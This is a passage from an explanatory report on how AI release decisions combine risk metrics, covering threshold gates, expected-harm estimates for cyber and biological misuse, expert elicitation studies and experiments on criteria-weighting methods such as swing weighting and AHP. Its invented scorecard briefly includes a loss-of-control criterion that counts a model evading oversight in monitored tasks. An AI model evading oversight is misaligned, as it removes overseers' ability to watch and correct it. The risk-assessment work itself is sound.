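The pilot also illustrates the case against gates. Both models met the inner threshold for unsupported statements, so it made no difference to the gate's result that Llama made them twice as often (3.2% against 1.6%). Gemini caught 80% of the relevant policy problems, but the inner threshold was "more than 80%", so it got only conditional approval. Ali and colleagues call this distinction meaningless without a confidence interval, which the pilot lacked because nobody had recorded the sample sizes.

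Some of the floors also look arbitrary. Under the completeness threshold, a system that left out 44% of the elements a memo should contain could have qualified for wider use. For irrelevant content, the bank had mistakenly set the inner threshold looser than the outer one.

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that adding gates increases rejections, and they recommend gating only metrics tied to a material harm. They predict that gates will lead to fewer later-reversed approvals than any weighted average of the same metrics would, but they haven't tested this. A bank can tolerate a conditional approval more easily than an AI developer can, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can't later narrow its scope.

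### Expected harm as a common scale

A third approach is to convert every metric into the amount of harm it implies. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected annual harm from each type of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm per success. They add up the results across types of attack and subtract the harm that would occur without AI. If N and h stay fixed, the total is a weighted sum of the success probabilities, with weights of N × h. Suppose criminals attempt one attack 1,000 times a year and each success costs $5 million, while they attempt another ten times a year and each success costs $500 million. A model that raises the success rate of either by one percentage point adds $50 million of expected harm, so the two increases count equally.

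Expected harm uses estimates that evidence can contradict, such as 1,000 attempts a year, whereas a weight of 0.4 on biology can't be shown to be false. It also avoids dilution, since adding a harmless row adds zero to the total. But any attack the analyst fails to think of also counts as zero.

Some value judgements remain. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, partly to avoid adding a disputed conversion between them. Possible conversions can differ by a factor of 200. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Treating those as equally bad would value a death at $20 million. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a severity scale whose top level includes more than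 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Treating those as equally bad would value a death at $100,000. Neither definition is meant to put a price on a death, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent.

Analysts can also disagree about how to structure the calculation. An attack with several necessary stages succeeds only if every stage does, so the analyst multiplies the stages' probabilities. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10% chance of working, the stage has a 19% chance of success. Anterola and colleagues warn that counting only one route would understate the risk of biological attacks, because attackers may have several ways to obtain or spread a pathogen.

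### Where the probabilities come from

There is little data on most of these quantities, so researchers ask experts to estimate them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot run by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The pilot covered one step of a cyberattack on a large company, developing and deploying malware. SaferAI told experts that criminals without AI succeed at this step 25% of the time. The experts then saw five security puzzles of increasing difficulty and, for each, estimated the success rate if that puzzle was the hardest the criminals' AI model could solve. They worked in two groups, first estimating alone, then discussing their answers within the group and revising them.

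For the hardest puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours, the final estimates were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group and 38% and 38% in the other. The average increase over the 25% baseline was 3.6 times as large in the first group. Its members thought that such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other group thought that isolated puzzles were weak evidence about the messier work of developing real malware. The experts had seen the same test results, so measuring the model better on those puzzles wouldn't have resolved their disagreement. The sample was tiny, because only seven experts completed the exercise and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

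*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a later and larger SaferAI project, models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed the results in a workshop and revised their estimates.

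Estimating the quantities took so much work that the human experts covered only one of the nine risk models, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, which had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI capability. For the other eight, the researchers used five experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The human experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but some of their other estimates were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' results for the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

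The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several specified capabilities. Counting only 100,000 deaths per epidemic, expected deaths rise from 300 to 1,500 a year.

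*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* likewise converts test results into an estimate of annual deaths. Six experts and five "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record, reviewed the report and gave medians similar to the author's, all with high uncertainty. Their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers tend to stay close to a finished estimate. Murray and colleagues list this as a risk in their own expert reviews.

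### Estimates compared with weights

Expected harm seems at least as uncertain as the weights it replaces. The two committees' exchange rates between biology and everyday harms differ by a factor of four. Experts in the SaferAI pilot differed by nearly as much about a single step of a single attack, before anyone had estimated the number of attackers or the damage. The comparison is loose, because the committees are invented and SaferAI didn't ask its experts for weights.

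Multiplication also compounds the errors. If four independent quantities are each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, their product is uncertain by about a factor of four, or by a factor of sixteen if all the errors point the same way. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that most current models assume independence with little justification. Five quantities have ten pairs that could be correlated, and ten quantities have 45.

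Expected harm has no upper limit, unlike a weighted average. In the ransomware study, a few very high values pulled the human experts' mean estimate above the 75th percentile of the distribution.

Even so, a very uncertain estimate can settle a decision if it is far enough from the limit. Anterola and colleagues put annual global cyber losses without AI at $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. Varying the starting figure across its interval gives estimates from $14 billion to $136 billion, but even the low end is far above their $1 billion reference point. For access limited to vetted users, the estimate is below $1 billion when the starting figure is at its central value, but within a factor of two of $1 billion when it is near the top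 of its interval, so the inputs matter much more.

These figures depend on the authors' assumptions about how AI changes attacks and how much restricted access helps, and they leave out the benefits of AI for cyber defence. The reference point is also imperfect because the legal figure of $1 billion applies to a single incident, not a year's total.

The strongest argument for expected harm is that evidence can correct some of the estimates it relies on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of whether access to AI models improves people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After the forecasters saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk fell within a notably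 narrower range, although seeing other people's answers can produce agreement without improving accuracy.

A trial can test how AI affects laboratory skills, but not how many attackers there will be or how many deaths they would cause. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biological attacks is too thin to support even a minimum threshold, because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that there are no outcomes to check the model against. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some data, but Jackson and colleagues report that sources disagree widely about the damage. They also expect the baseline without AI to become harder to measure as more attackers use it.

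## Experiments comparing methods of asking for weights

The weights people give depend on how an analyst asks for them, sometimes enough to change what they choose. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) had 407 people weight their own criteria for choosing a job by five methods. For 31% of them, the top-ranked job was not the same under all five.

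### The methods

The invented scorecard needs scales with real units before anyone can weight it. Suppose a rate of 0% earns 100 points on every criterion, and a model scores 0 on all four if it answers 20% of hazardous biology requests, completes 50% of simulated cyberattacks, evades oversight in 1% of monitored tasks and makes a harmful error in 5% of ordinary answers. On these scales, the invented model's scores of 55, 62, 80 and 95 correspond to rates of 9%, 19%, 0.2% and 0.25%.

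In direct rating, an assessor rates the importance of each criterion from 0 to 100, and the analyst divides each rating by the total. In point allocation, the assessor divides 100 points among the criteria. Neither method requires her to imagine a particular model. According to *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012), people who repeat the exercise give more stable answers with direct rating, because point allocation makes them keep track of the points they have left.

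SMART, the Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique, starts from the least important criterion. The assessor gives that criterion, such as everyday harms, 10 points and rates the others against it, so a criterion that matters five times as much gets 50. There is no upper limit on points. The original version did not tie importance to the ranges of the scales, but its designer, Ward Edwards, later helped produce a version that does.

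Swing weighting starts instead from the most important improvement. The assessor imagines a model with the worst result on all four criteria and chooses which one she would improve first. If she chooses biology, it gets 100 points, and she scores the other improvements relative to that, for example 80 for cyber, 70 for loss of control and 60 for everyday harms. The total is 310, so biology's weight is 100/310, or 0.323.

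The analyst can now check whether the respondent's answers are consistent. Loss of control and everyday harms total 130 points, so fixing both should matter more to the respondent than fixing biology alone. She disagrees and says the two options are about equally valuable, so she lowers loss of control to 60 and everyday harms to 40.

| Criterion | First answer | Weight | Revised answer | Weight |
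|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 100 | 0.323 | 100 | 0.357 |
| Cyber misuse | 80 | 0.258 | 80 | 0.286 |
| Loss of control | 70 | 0.226 | 60 | 0.214 |
| Everyday harms | 60 | 0.194 | 40 | 0.143 |
| Composite score of the invented model | | 70.2 | | 68.1 |

With a cut-off of 70, this single follow-up question changes the verdict from release to no release.

Trade-off questions involve two imaginary models that differ on only two criteria. Model A answers no hazardous biology requests but completes 50% of the cyberattacks. Model B completes none of the attacks but answers 20% of the biology requests. If the assessor prefers A, biology has the larger weight. The analyst then makes A worse on biology until she finds the two models equally good. If that happens when A answers 4% of the requests, a biology score of 80, then

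80 × w(biology) = 100 × w(cyber)

and the weight on cyber is 0.8 times the weight on biology. Two more comparisons settle all four weights, because they must sum to 1. The analyst has to know how raw results convert into points before asking, since 4% is worth 80 points only if the scale is linear.

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, the assessor compares criteria two at a time. For each pair she says which is more important and by how much, using phrases that run from "equally important" (1) to "extremely more important" (9). The analyst enters these ratios in a matrix A and solves Aw = λw for the largest possible λ. The solution w, rescaled to sum to 1, gives the weights. If the answers are perfectly consistent, λ equals the number of criteria, n. *Stakeholder priorities for sustaining operations and maintenance of school sanitation facilities*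 (2026), which applies AHP to schools in Kampala, gives the standard measure of inconsistency:

consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

The scale can make consistent answers impossible. To be consistent, an assessor who calls each criterion "slightly more important" (3) than the next one down would have to rate biology 27 times as important as everyday harms, but the scale stops at 9.

The best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei published in 2015, usually needs fewer comparisons. The assessor picks the most important and least important criteria. On a scale from 1 to 9, she rates how much more important the top criterion is than each of the others, then how much more important each of the others is than the bottom one. Software finds the weights whose ratios come closest to these answers.

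| Method | What the assessor judges | Answers needed for four criteria | Does the question mention the scales' ranges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating or point allocation | Importance of each criterion | 4 numbers | No |
| SMART | Importance relative to the lowest criterion | A ranking and 3 numbers | Not in the original version |
| Swing weighting | Improvements from worst to best | A ranking and 3 numbers | Yes |
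| Trade-off questions | Pairs of imaginary models | 3, or 6 to check every pair | Yes |
| AHP | Importance of one criterion against another | 6 comparisons | No |
| Best-worst method | Importance against the top and bottom criteria | 2 choices and 5 comparisons | No |

### Asking the same people in different ways

*An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights in Additive Utility Models* (Schoemaker and Waid, 1982) reports an early experiment in which 70 people evaluated hypothetical college applicants on verbal and quantitative SAT scores, high-school grades and extracurricular activities. Participants gave weights by answering trade-off questions, using AHP and allocating 100 points. Schoemaker and Waid also used regression to estimate each person's implicit weights from their overall ratings of 10 or 15 applicants, and included equal weights as a fifth method.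 Each participant then compared 20 pairs of applicants, which showed how well each set of weights predicted that person's choices.

The weights differed systematically between methods. AHP spread them out most and point allocation least, according to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's summary of the experiment. On average, though, the methods predicted choices about equally well, except for equal weights, which were clearly worse. This conflicts with Dawes's case for equal weights. The results may differ because Dawes mostly predicted outcomes such as grades, whereas Schoemaker and Waid predicted the judgements of the same people who had supplied the weights.

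Two methods can also be equally accurate and still disagree. If each correctly predicts 16 of a person's 20 pairwise choices, they can give opposite predictions for up to eight of them.

In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 people weight criteria for choosing a nuclear waste site in the United States, a problem with stakes closer to those of AI safety. They compared four methods: swing weighting, trade-off questions, a ratio method similar to SMART, and "pricing out", in which people put a money value on improvements.

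No method did well on all three of Borcherding and colleagues' tests. Trade-off answers were the least consistent. Pricing out produced weights unlike those from any other method, but they came closest to the weights of Department of Energy managers. The ratio and swing methods were fairly consistent and agreed with each other reasonably well, but their weights matched the managers' so poorly that the researchers doubted their usefulness. Matching the managers is evidence of validity only if the managers' weights were sound. All three tests concerned weights, so they don't show whether anyone's preferred site changed.

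Borcherding and colleagues measured agreement between methods by correlation, which can be high even when two sets of weights lead to different verdicts. The weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have a correlation of exactly 1 with the weights 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, but the invented model fails with the first set, scoring 66.1, and passes with the second, scoring 71.6.

For this reason, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen compared the ratios between weights. Their participants, mostly students, each named three jobs they could realistically take, chose two to five criteria, and scored the jobs. They then weighted the criteria using direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, trade-off questions and AHP, in random order. Some used the usual AHP scale and others a "balanced" one, which keeps the phrases but replaces most of the numbers with smaller ones. The table gives average ratios, with ranges where several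 groups used the same method.

| Method | Most important criterion relative to the second | Largest ratio between any two of four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 1.31–1.62 | 3.84 |
| SMART | 1.46–1.83 | 6.09 |
| Swing weighting | 1.23–1.45 | 3.47 |
| Trade-off questions | 1.36–1.56 | 4.43 |
| AHP, usual scale | 3.76–3.93 | 6.76–7.50 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 2.17–2.44 | 5.01–6.10 |

Depending on the pair of methods compared, both ranked the same job first for 75% to 89% of participants. All five methods ranked the jobs in exactly the same order for 56% of participants.

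The experiment probably overstates agreement in some ways. Participants ranked their criteria once at the start, and the researchers used that ranking to word the later questions, which discouraged participants from changing the order. Some people may also have named a job that was best on every criterion, so no weights could have changed their choice. But the experiment may also overstate how much the methods disagree, because each person used each method only once. People contradict themselves even within a single method, so some of the 31% might have switched jobs if they had answered the same questions twice.

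### Disagreement between people

*Does technique matter* (Van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues, 2014) gives evidence that weights can differ between methods without changing the choice, and that people can disagree about weights whichever method they use. Sixty Dutch and Canadian students weighted 14 criteria for deciding which health treatments to fund. They all used a five-point rating scale, and groups of 15 also used one other technique.

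When van Til and colleagues averaged the weights across each group, the two techniques agreed well, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.97. Within individuals, the average correlation was only 0.43 to 0.66. When they used the weights to calculate a treatment's overall value, the group averages were between 45% and 47% of the maximum with either technique. Averaging across people therefore removed most of the technique's effect.

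However, the technique affected how far people disagreed. Individual results ranged from 38% to 59% for the 15 students who compared criteria in pairs, as in AHP. They ranged only from 43% to 47% for the 15 who used best-worst scaling (not the best-worst method), in which people see a few criteria at a time and pick the most and least important. If funding had required 50%, at least one student in the pairwise group would have approved the treatment, but none in the best-worst scaling group would have. Some of the difference could be chance because the groups were so small.

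Experiments with professionals suggest that expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Does choice of multicriteria method matter?*, Hobbs, Chankong and colleagues (1992) had US Army Corps of Engineers planners assess urban water supply plans, and the decisions depended at least as much on the method as on which planner applied it. The methods differed in their combining rules as well as in how they asked for weights, so weighting alone does not explain that result. In *An evaluation of multi‐criteria methods in integrated assessment of climate policy*, Bell, Hobbs and colleagues (2001) ran a similar exercise with climate experts and policymakers, and the results again often differed significantly between methods.

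*Prioritisation of food-borne parasites in Europe, 2016* (Bouwknegt, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2018) reports a more reassuring result. About 35 specialists, trained in both direct rating and swing weighting, used each method to weight the same seven criteria. Most of the average weights differed by 0.03 or less, but the weight for the share of cases that are fatal rose from 0.15 under direct rating to 0.22 under swing weighting. A shift of 0.07 between two criteria can move the invented model's composite by at most 2.8 points, because its highest and lowest scores are 40 points apart. That would not be enough to block the release under equal weights. The reported weights are group averages, though, and individual answers may have agreed less closely.

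### Why the answers differ

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute this to people choosing from a narrow set of numbers. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, and 44% did so in SMART. Hardly anyone went above 100 in SMART or below 10 in swing weighting, although the rules allowed both. They suspect that many people use the numbers only to show a ranking. Someone ranking four criteria would pick four convenient numbers, and the analyst would then treat the ratios between them as exchange rates.

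Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, illustrates this with a person who gives four criteria 10, 20, 40 and 70 points in SMART but 70, 80, 90 and 100 in swing weighting. If biology gets the most points and everyday harms the fewest in both cases, the invented model scores 63.4 with the SMART weights and 71.0 with the swing weights. The verdict changes even though the person ranked the criteria in the same order both times.

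The average effect is smaller than this. If the weights are evenly spaced and have the largest ratios in the table above, the invented model scores 66.6 with swing weighting, 64.7 with SMART and about 64.2 with the AHP version that had the widest spread. This rough calculation suggests the choice of method typically matters if a model is within two or three points of the cut-off, although some individuals' answers will vary more.

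The best evidence for the explanation comes from the two AHP scales. "Strongly more important" means a ratio of 5 on the usual scale and 2.33 on the balanced one. If people had been thinking about ratios, they would have chosen the phrase much less often on the usual scale, but it made up 22% of answers there and 18% on the balanced scale. The choice of scale can change the weights a great deal. If an assessor calls each criterion "slightly more important" than the next, biology gets a weight of about 0.61 on the usual scale, where ratios are capped at 9, and about 0.42 on the balanced scale, where the phrase means a ratio of 1.5.

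Another explanation is that some methods ask about importance in general, while others ask about a particular improvement. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, by Fischer (1995), found that people ignored the scales' ranges when they rated importance directly. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's results fit this explanation less well. Their versions of SMART and swing weighting both mentioned the ranges and differed mainly in whether they started from 10 or from 100, but SMART produced a much wider spread. Swing weighting and trade-off questions are far less alike, yet they gave similar average ratios, although they put different jobs first for 19% of people. Mentioning the ranges in AHP also made no difference, but the participants had already seen them in other parts of the experiment.

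A more fundamental possibility is that people have no settled weights until someone asks. Riabacke and colleagues describe research by Lichtenstein and Slovic, who concluded that people often form preferences while answering, especially when the choice is unfamiliar and their goals conflict. This seems likely to apply to AI releases, since few people have had to decide how much cyber risk offsets a given biological risk. This explanation is compatible with the others, because a person without a settled view has more reason to rely on round numbers and on the wording of the question. If it is right, a follow-up question like the one in the swing example may help to create the assessor's view as well as reveal it.

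### The case for each method

Nobody can observe people's true weights, so experiments can't show which method is best by comparing answers with them. An early study, *Learning and recovering value functions*, attributed the shortage of hard evidence to this problem. The alternative tests all have weaknesses. Methods that agree may share a bias, consistent answers may still be wrong, and weights that match a person's unaided choices match the judgments the analysis is supposed to improve.

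The argument for trade-off questions is that they ask directly for the exchange rate that the weighted average needs. Hobbs (1980) argued that they guarantee valid weights and that rating doesn't, and found that the two methods led to different choices of location for power plants. The guarantee holds only if people can answer the questions reliably. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, 35 of 373 participants gave trade-off answers implying that one of their chosen criteria had zero weight. Borcherding and colleagues recommend keeping the method but having an analyst work through the contradictions with each person. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants worked alone on a website and got no feedback on their consistency, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well that would work.

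Supporters of AHP can reply that it belongs to a different theory from the weighted average, with its own scales and principles, which is how Vargas treats it in *Comparison of Three Multicriteria Decision Making Theories*. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen disagree because the questions are so similar. The reply also does little to help a developer who puts AHP weights into a weighted average, since the formula uses them as exchange rates anyway. A better defence is that the numbers from 1 to 9 are at fault. Switching to the balanced scale cut the average ratio between the top two criteria from about 3.8 to 2.3 and made the answers more consistent.

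Swing weighting accounts for the ranges without requiring pairs of imaginary models. *Determining essential priorities for future investigation*, a 2026 protocol for setting priorities in cancer research, uses it for its "theoretical robustness in capturing preference trade-offs". The experiments support it less than the theory does, because of its poor match with the Department of Energy managers and people's habit of answering in multiples of ten.

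Direct rating is quick and needs little explanation, and the Army planners generally preferred simple, transparent methods. But Hobbs and colleagues found strong evidence that weights from direct rating are likely to misstate the trade-offs people would accept. *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare* (2019) also rates direct rating's risk of bias as high. It rates the risk as moderate for AHP and moderate to high for SMART combined with swing weighting, though these ratings are partly the reviewers' personal judgement. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen don't recommend any of the methods over the others. They advise analysts to use more than one and investigate the differences.

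### From job choices to AI releases

Members of a release committee would probably tend to answer with round numbers too, since the tendency doesn't depend on the subject being jobs. The studies of planners and climate experts show that professionals' results also vary with the method. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* reports that 25 healthcare decision makers in Russia ranked the criteria for funding rare-disease drugs differently under direct rating and swing weighting.

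The 31% figure doesn't apply directly to release decisions, because it is the share of people whose favourite among three jobs changed, whereas a release committee compares one model with a cut-off. A committee's weights may be less stable than the students', because its members have no experience of a biological attack made possible by AI, while students know roughly what a higher salary or a longer commute would mean for them. But committee members may also know much more about the tests and have time to discuss their answers, which could make their weights more stable. None of these experiments measured which effect is larger.

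Trade-off questions are also harder to use for catastrophic outcomes. One might ask how many fewer everyday errors would make up for a greater risk of mass deaths. Some committee members may reject the question, or say that no number is enough. A weighted average can't represent that answer if everyday harms have any positive weight, but a gate on biology can. The job experiment doesn't help here, because its participants chose the criteria themselves and had no reason to include one they would refuse to trade.

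There is also little evidence about weighting biases from real decisions. *There is hope in attribute weighting* (2000) notes that the literature on practical applications doesn't discuss these biases and asks whether they occur only in experiments. Pöyhönen's simpler explanation is that analysts working on real decisions don't check for the biases.

A committee could check whether the weighting method changes its verdict by weighting its criteria with two methods, ideally before seeing the model's scores. Hobbs and Meier (1994), in *Multicriteria methods for resource planning*, compared direct and trade-off weights among planners and interest groups advising Seattle's electricity utility, and recommend using at least two methods. For four criteria, swing weighting and a full set of trade-off questions would require a ranking and nine further answers from each member. If both sets of weights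 lead to the same verdict, the committee doesn't need to decide which set is right. If they don't, the members can look for the answers that cause the difference and reconsider them. Members might not welcome the exercise, however. The climate experts and policymakers in Bell and colleagues' workshop recommended using several methods for policy decisions, but they liked deciding without any formal method best.

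## Experiments on how the list of criteria shapes the weights

Weights also depend on how finely a scorecard divides each kind of harm. The effect is clearest when every row has the same weight. The table shows the invented model's composite score when a scorecard splits one criterion into several rows that each keep its original score.

| List of criteria | Rows | Total weight of biology | Total weight of everyday harms | Composite | Verdict |
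|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row each | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 73.0 | Release |
| Everyday harms as three rows of 95 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 80.3 | Release |
| Biological misuse as two rows of 55 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 69.4 | Do not release |
| Biological misuse as three rows of 55 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 67.0 | Do not release |

Adding a second row for biology is enough to block the release, even though the model is the same and nobody has changed their mind about which harms matter most.

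Uneven lists are likely in AI testing because some tests are much easier to build than others. An automated test of ordinary answers costs far less than a laboratory trial with human volunteers, so a developer may have ten automated tests and one trial. If every test gets a row and every row counts equally, the domain that is cheapest to test gets the most weight. People who set weights by judgement could correct for this by giving each part of a divided criterion less weight, but in experiments they usually correct too little.

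### Splitting one criterion into several

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight criteria from three broad objectives. Different versions of the list described those objectives with three, four, five or six criteria in total. Under several weighting methods, people gave significantly more weight to the parts of the list with more detail. The bias was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's overall judgements of the options.

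In a similar experiment published the same year, Borcherding and von Winterfeldt had different people use differently structured lists. Splitting again changed the weights, and an objective also received more weight when it stood at a higher level of the list. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviewed five experiments on splitting bias. In all five, split and unsplit objectives received different weights.

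Data in Pöyhönen's thesis suggest that the effect can be large. Participants weighted two objectives, one with two criteria and one with four. On average, they gave each objective about half the weight when they compared the two directly. When they weighted the six criteria instead, the objective with four criteria received 0.64 in total, close to the 0.67 it would get if all six criteria had equal weight.

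In the invented scorecard, splitting biology into three rows would raise its weight from 0.25 to 0.5 if people did not adjust for the split at all. A smaller shift would still change the verdict, because the release fails once the weight passes 0.375, halfway between the two.

### The dispute over causes

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that the early experiments had drawn conclusions about individuals from group averages. Averages tend towards even weights because people disagree about which criteria matter most. Averages can also hide people who aren't biased, such as one participant in the data above who gave the larger objective a weight of 0.77 before the split and 0.79 after it.

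The objection casts more doubt on the size of the bias than on its existence. If every participant's weights for the parts added up to that person's weight for the whole, the averages would add up too. When the averages don't add up, at least some participants must have been inconsistent, though the averages don't show which ones.

In a later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) examined individuals directly. They found that individuals' weights changed when a criterion was split, but could fall as well as rise. This result helps to distinguish between the proposed explanations.

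Weber and colleagues thought that criteria come to mind more easily when a list spells them out. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, proposed instead that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. In a simple version of this idea, a person's stated weights are a mixture of equal weights per row and the weights they really hold. The composite is then

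S = λ × (average score of all rows) + (1 − λ) × (composite under the person's real weights)

where λ is the pull towards equal weights, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Suppose the invented example's second committee really holds weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which give the model 66.1, and that λ is 0.5. With four rows, the committee's stated weights give 69.6, and it blocks the release. With everyday harms in three rows, they give 73.2, and it approves. A pull of only 0.28 would be enough to produce approval with the longer list.

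Pöyhönen blames people's habit of using numbers mainly to show a ranking, combined with the rescaling of weights to sum to 1. Suppose someone gives biology, cyber, loss of control and everyday harms 100, 90, 80 and 70 points. If biology is then split into two equal halves, each should get 50 points and rank last. But if she ranks them last and keeps using steps of ten, the other three criteria get 100, 90 and 80 points and the halves get 70 and 60. Biology's combined weight then rises from 0.29 to 0.33.

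The same habit can also lower a weight. Suppose she starts with 70 points for biology, 40 for cyber, and 20 and 10 for the other two criteria. If she splits biology in half, each half is worth 35 points and should rank just below cyber. But if she extends her series to 100, 70, 40, 20 and 10, cyber gets 100 points and the two halves get 70 and 40, so biology's total weight falls from 0.50 to 0.46.

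Neither of the other explanations predicts a fall, since splitting a criterion makes it more noticeable and always increases its share of the rows. The falls are therefore some evidence for Pöyhönen's account, but they aren't decisive. People give slightly different numbers when they answer the same question twice, so some numbers would fall anyway. The causes could also operate together.

Some methods produce biased weights when a criterion is split, even if the person answers with perfect consistency. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed this for SMARTER, a simplified relative of SMART that calculates weights only from how a person ranks the criteria.

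### Grouping the rows into branches

A committee can avoid the simplest form of splitting bias by using hierarchical weighting. The committee first weights the main criteria, called branches, and then divides each branch's weight among the rows below it. If the four main criteria each keep a weight of 0.25, the invented model scores 73 however many rows biology has.

The grouping then matters instead. Suppose a committee puts biology and cyber under the heading "misuse" and gives misuse, loss of control and everyday harms a third of the weight each. Biology and cyber get a sixth each, and the composite rises from 73 to 77.8. If the committee puts all three dangerous capabilities under one heading and weights it equally with everyday harms, the composite is 80.3. Listing everyday harms as three of six equally weighted rows gives the same composite, because everyday harms again get half the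 weight.

Marttunen and colleagues use the term asymmetry bias for this effect, in which rows in large branches each get less weight than rows in small ones. They looked for it in 61 published environmental and energy applications of MCDA, which reported 230 sets of weights, some from one person and others averaged across a group. In 71% of the 103 sets from cases with uneven branches, the average row in the smallest branch had more weight than the average row in the largest. In about a third of the 103, the ratio of those two averages was close to the ratio of the branch sizes, as it would be if people gave the two branches equal weight regardless of size.

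They also examined 20 sets in which the heaviest row was not in the heaviest branch. In 17 of them, or 85%, that row was in the smallest branch. The paper's summary table wrongly applies the 85% to a larger group of 65 sets, where the correct figure is 42, or 65%. The result is partly arithmetic, because a branch without the most weight is more likely to contain the heaviest row if its weight is divided among few rows.

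These were real decisions, so they complement the experiments, but nobody assigned the structures at random. A small branch may hold broader or more important objectives than a large one. For example, cost was a main objective with no subdivisions in thirteen cases, and people may have had good reasons to give it more weight than one of several ecological indicators. Some cases also contributed as many as 25 sets of weights, so the 103 sets are not independent.

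Individual weights were also smaller on longer lists, an effect that needs no psychological explanation. In applications with five or fewer rows, the largest weight averaged 0.40, and only 3% of rows had a weight of 0.05 or less. With more than fifteen rows, the largest weight averaged 0.18, and 71% of rows were at or below 0.05. If biology had a weight of 0.05, a fall in its score from 55 to 15 would lower the composite by only two points, which may be reason enough for a committee with a long scorecard to want a gate.

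What a criterion measures and what it is called can also affect its weight. Marttunen and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment on pollution control in which people gave too much weight to emissions compared with the illness that emissions cause. Most criteria on an AI scorecard are indirect measures of this kind. For instance, a test counts completed simulated attacks, while the harm is damage to real companies. In the real applications, environmental objectives had an average weight of 0.38 and economic ones 0.22. This difference isn't clear evidence of bias, because although people may consider environmental goals morally superior, many participants also represented environmental interests and few would have paid the costs.

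### Whether people give weights that are too equal

Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence of equalising bias, the tendency to give every criterion similar weight. In 96 sets of weights for two to four main objectives, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. The lowest was more than 80% of the highest in only 5% of sets. Even in cases that divided the decision into economic, social and environmental objectives, where equal weights might seem natural, the lowest weight exceeded 75% of the highest in only five of 55 sets.

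This shows that people rarely settle on equal weights, but a weaker bias toward them could remain. Someone whose real weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 might state 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are unequal but still too close together. Detecting this error requires knowing the real weights, which can't be determined from the published applications.

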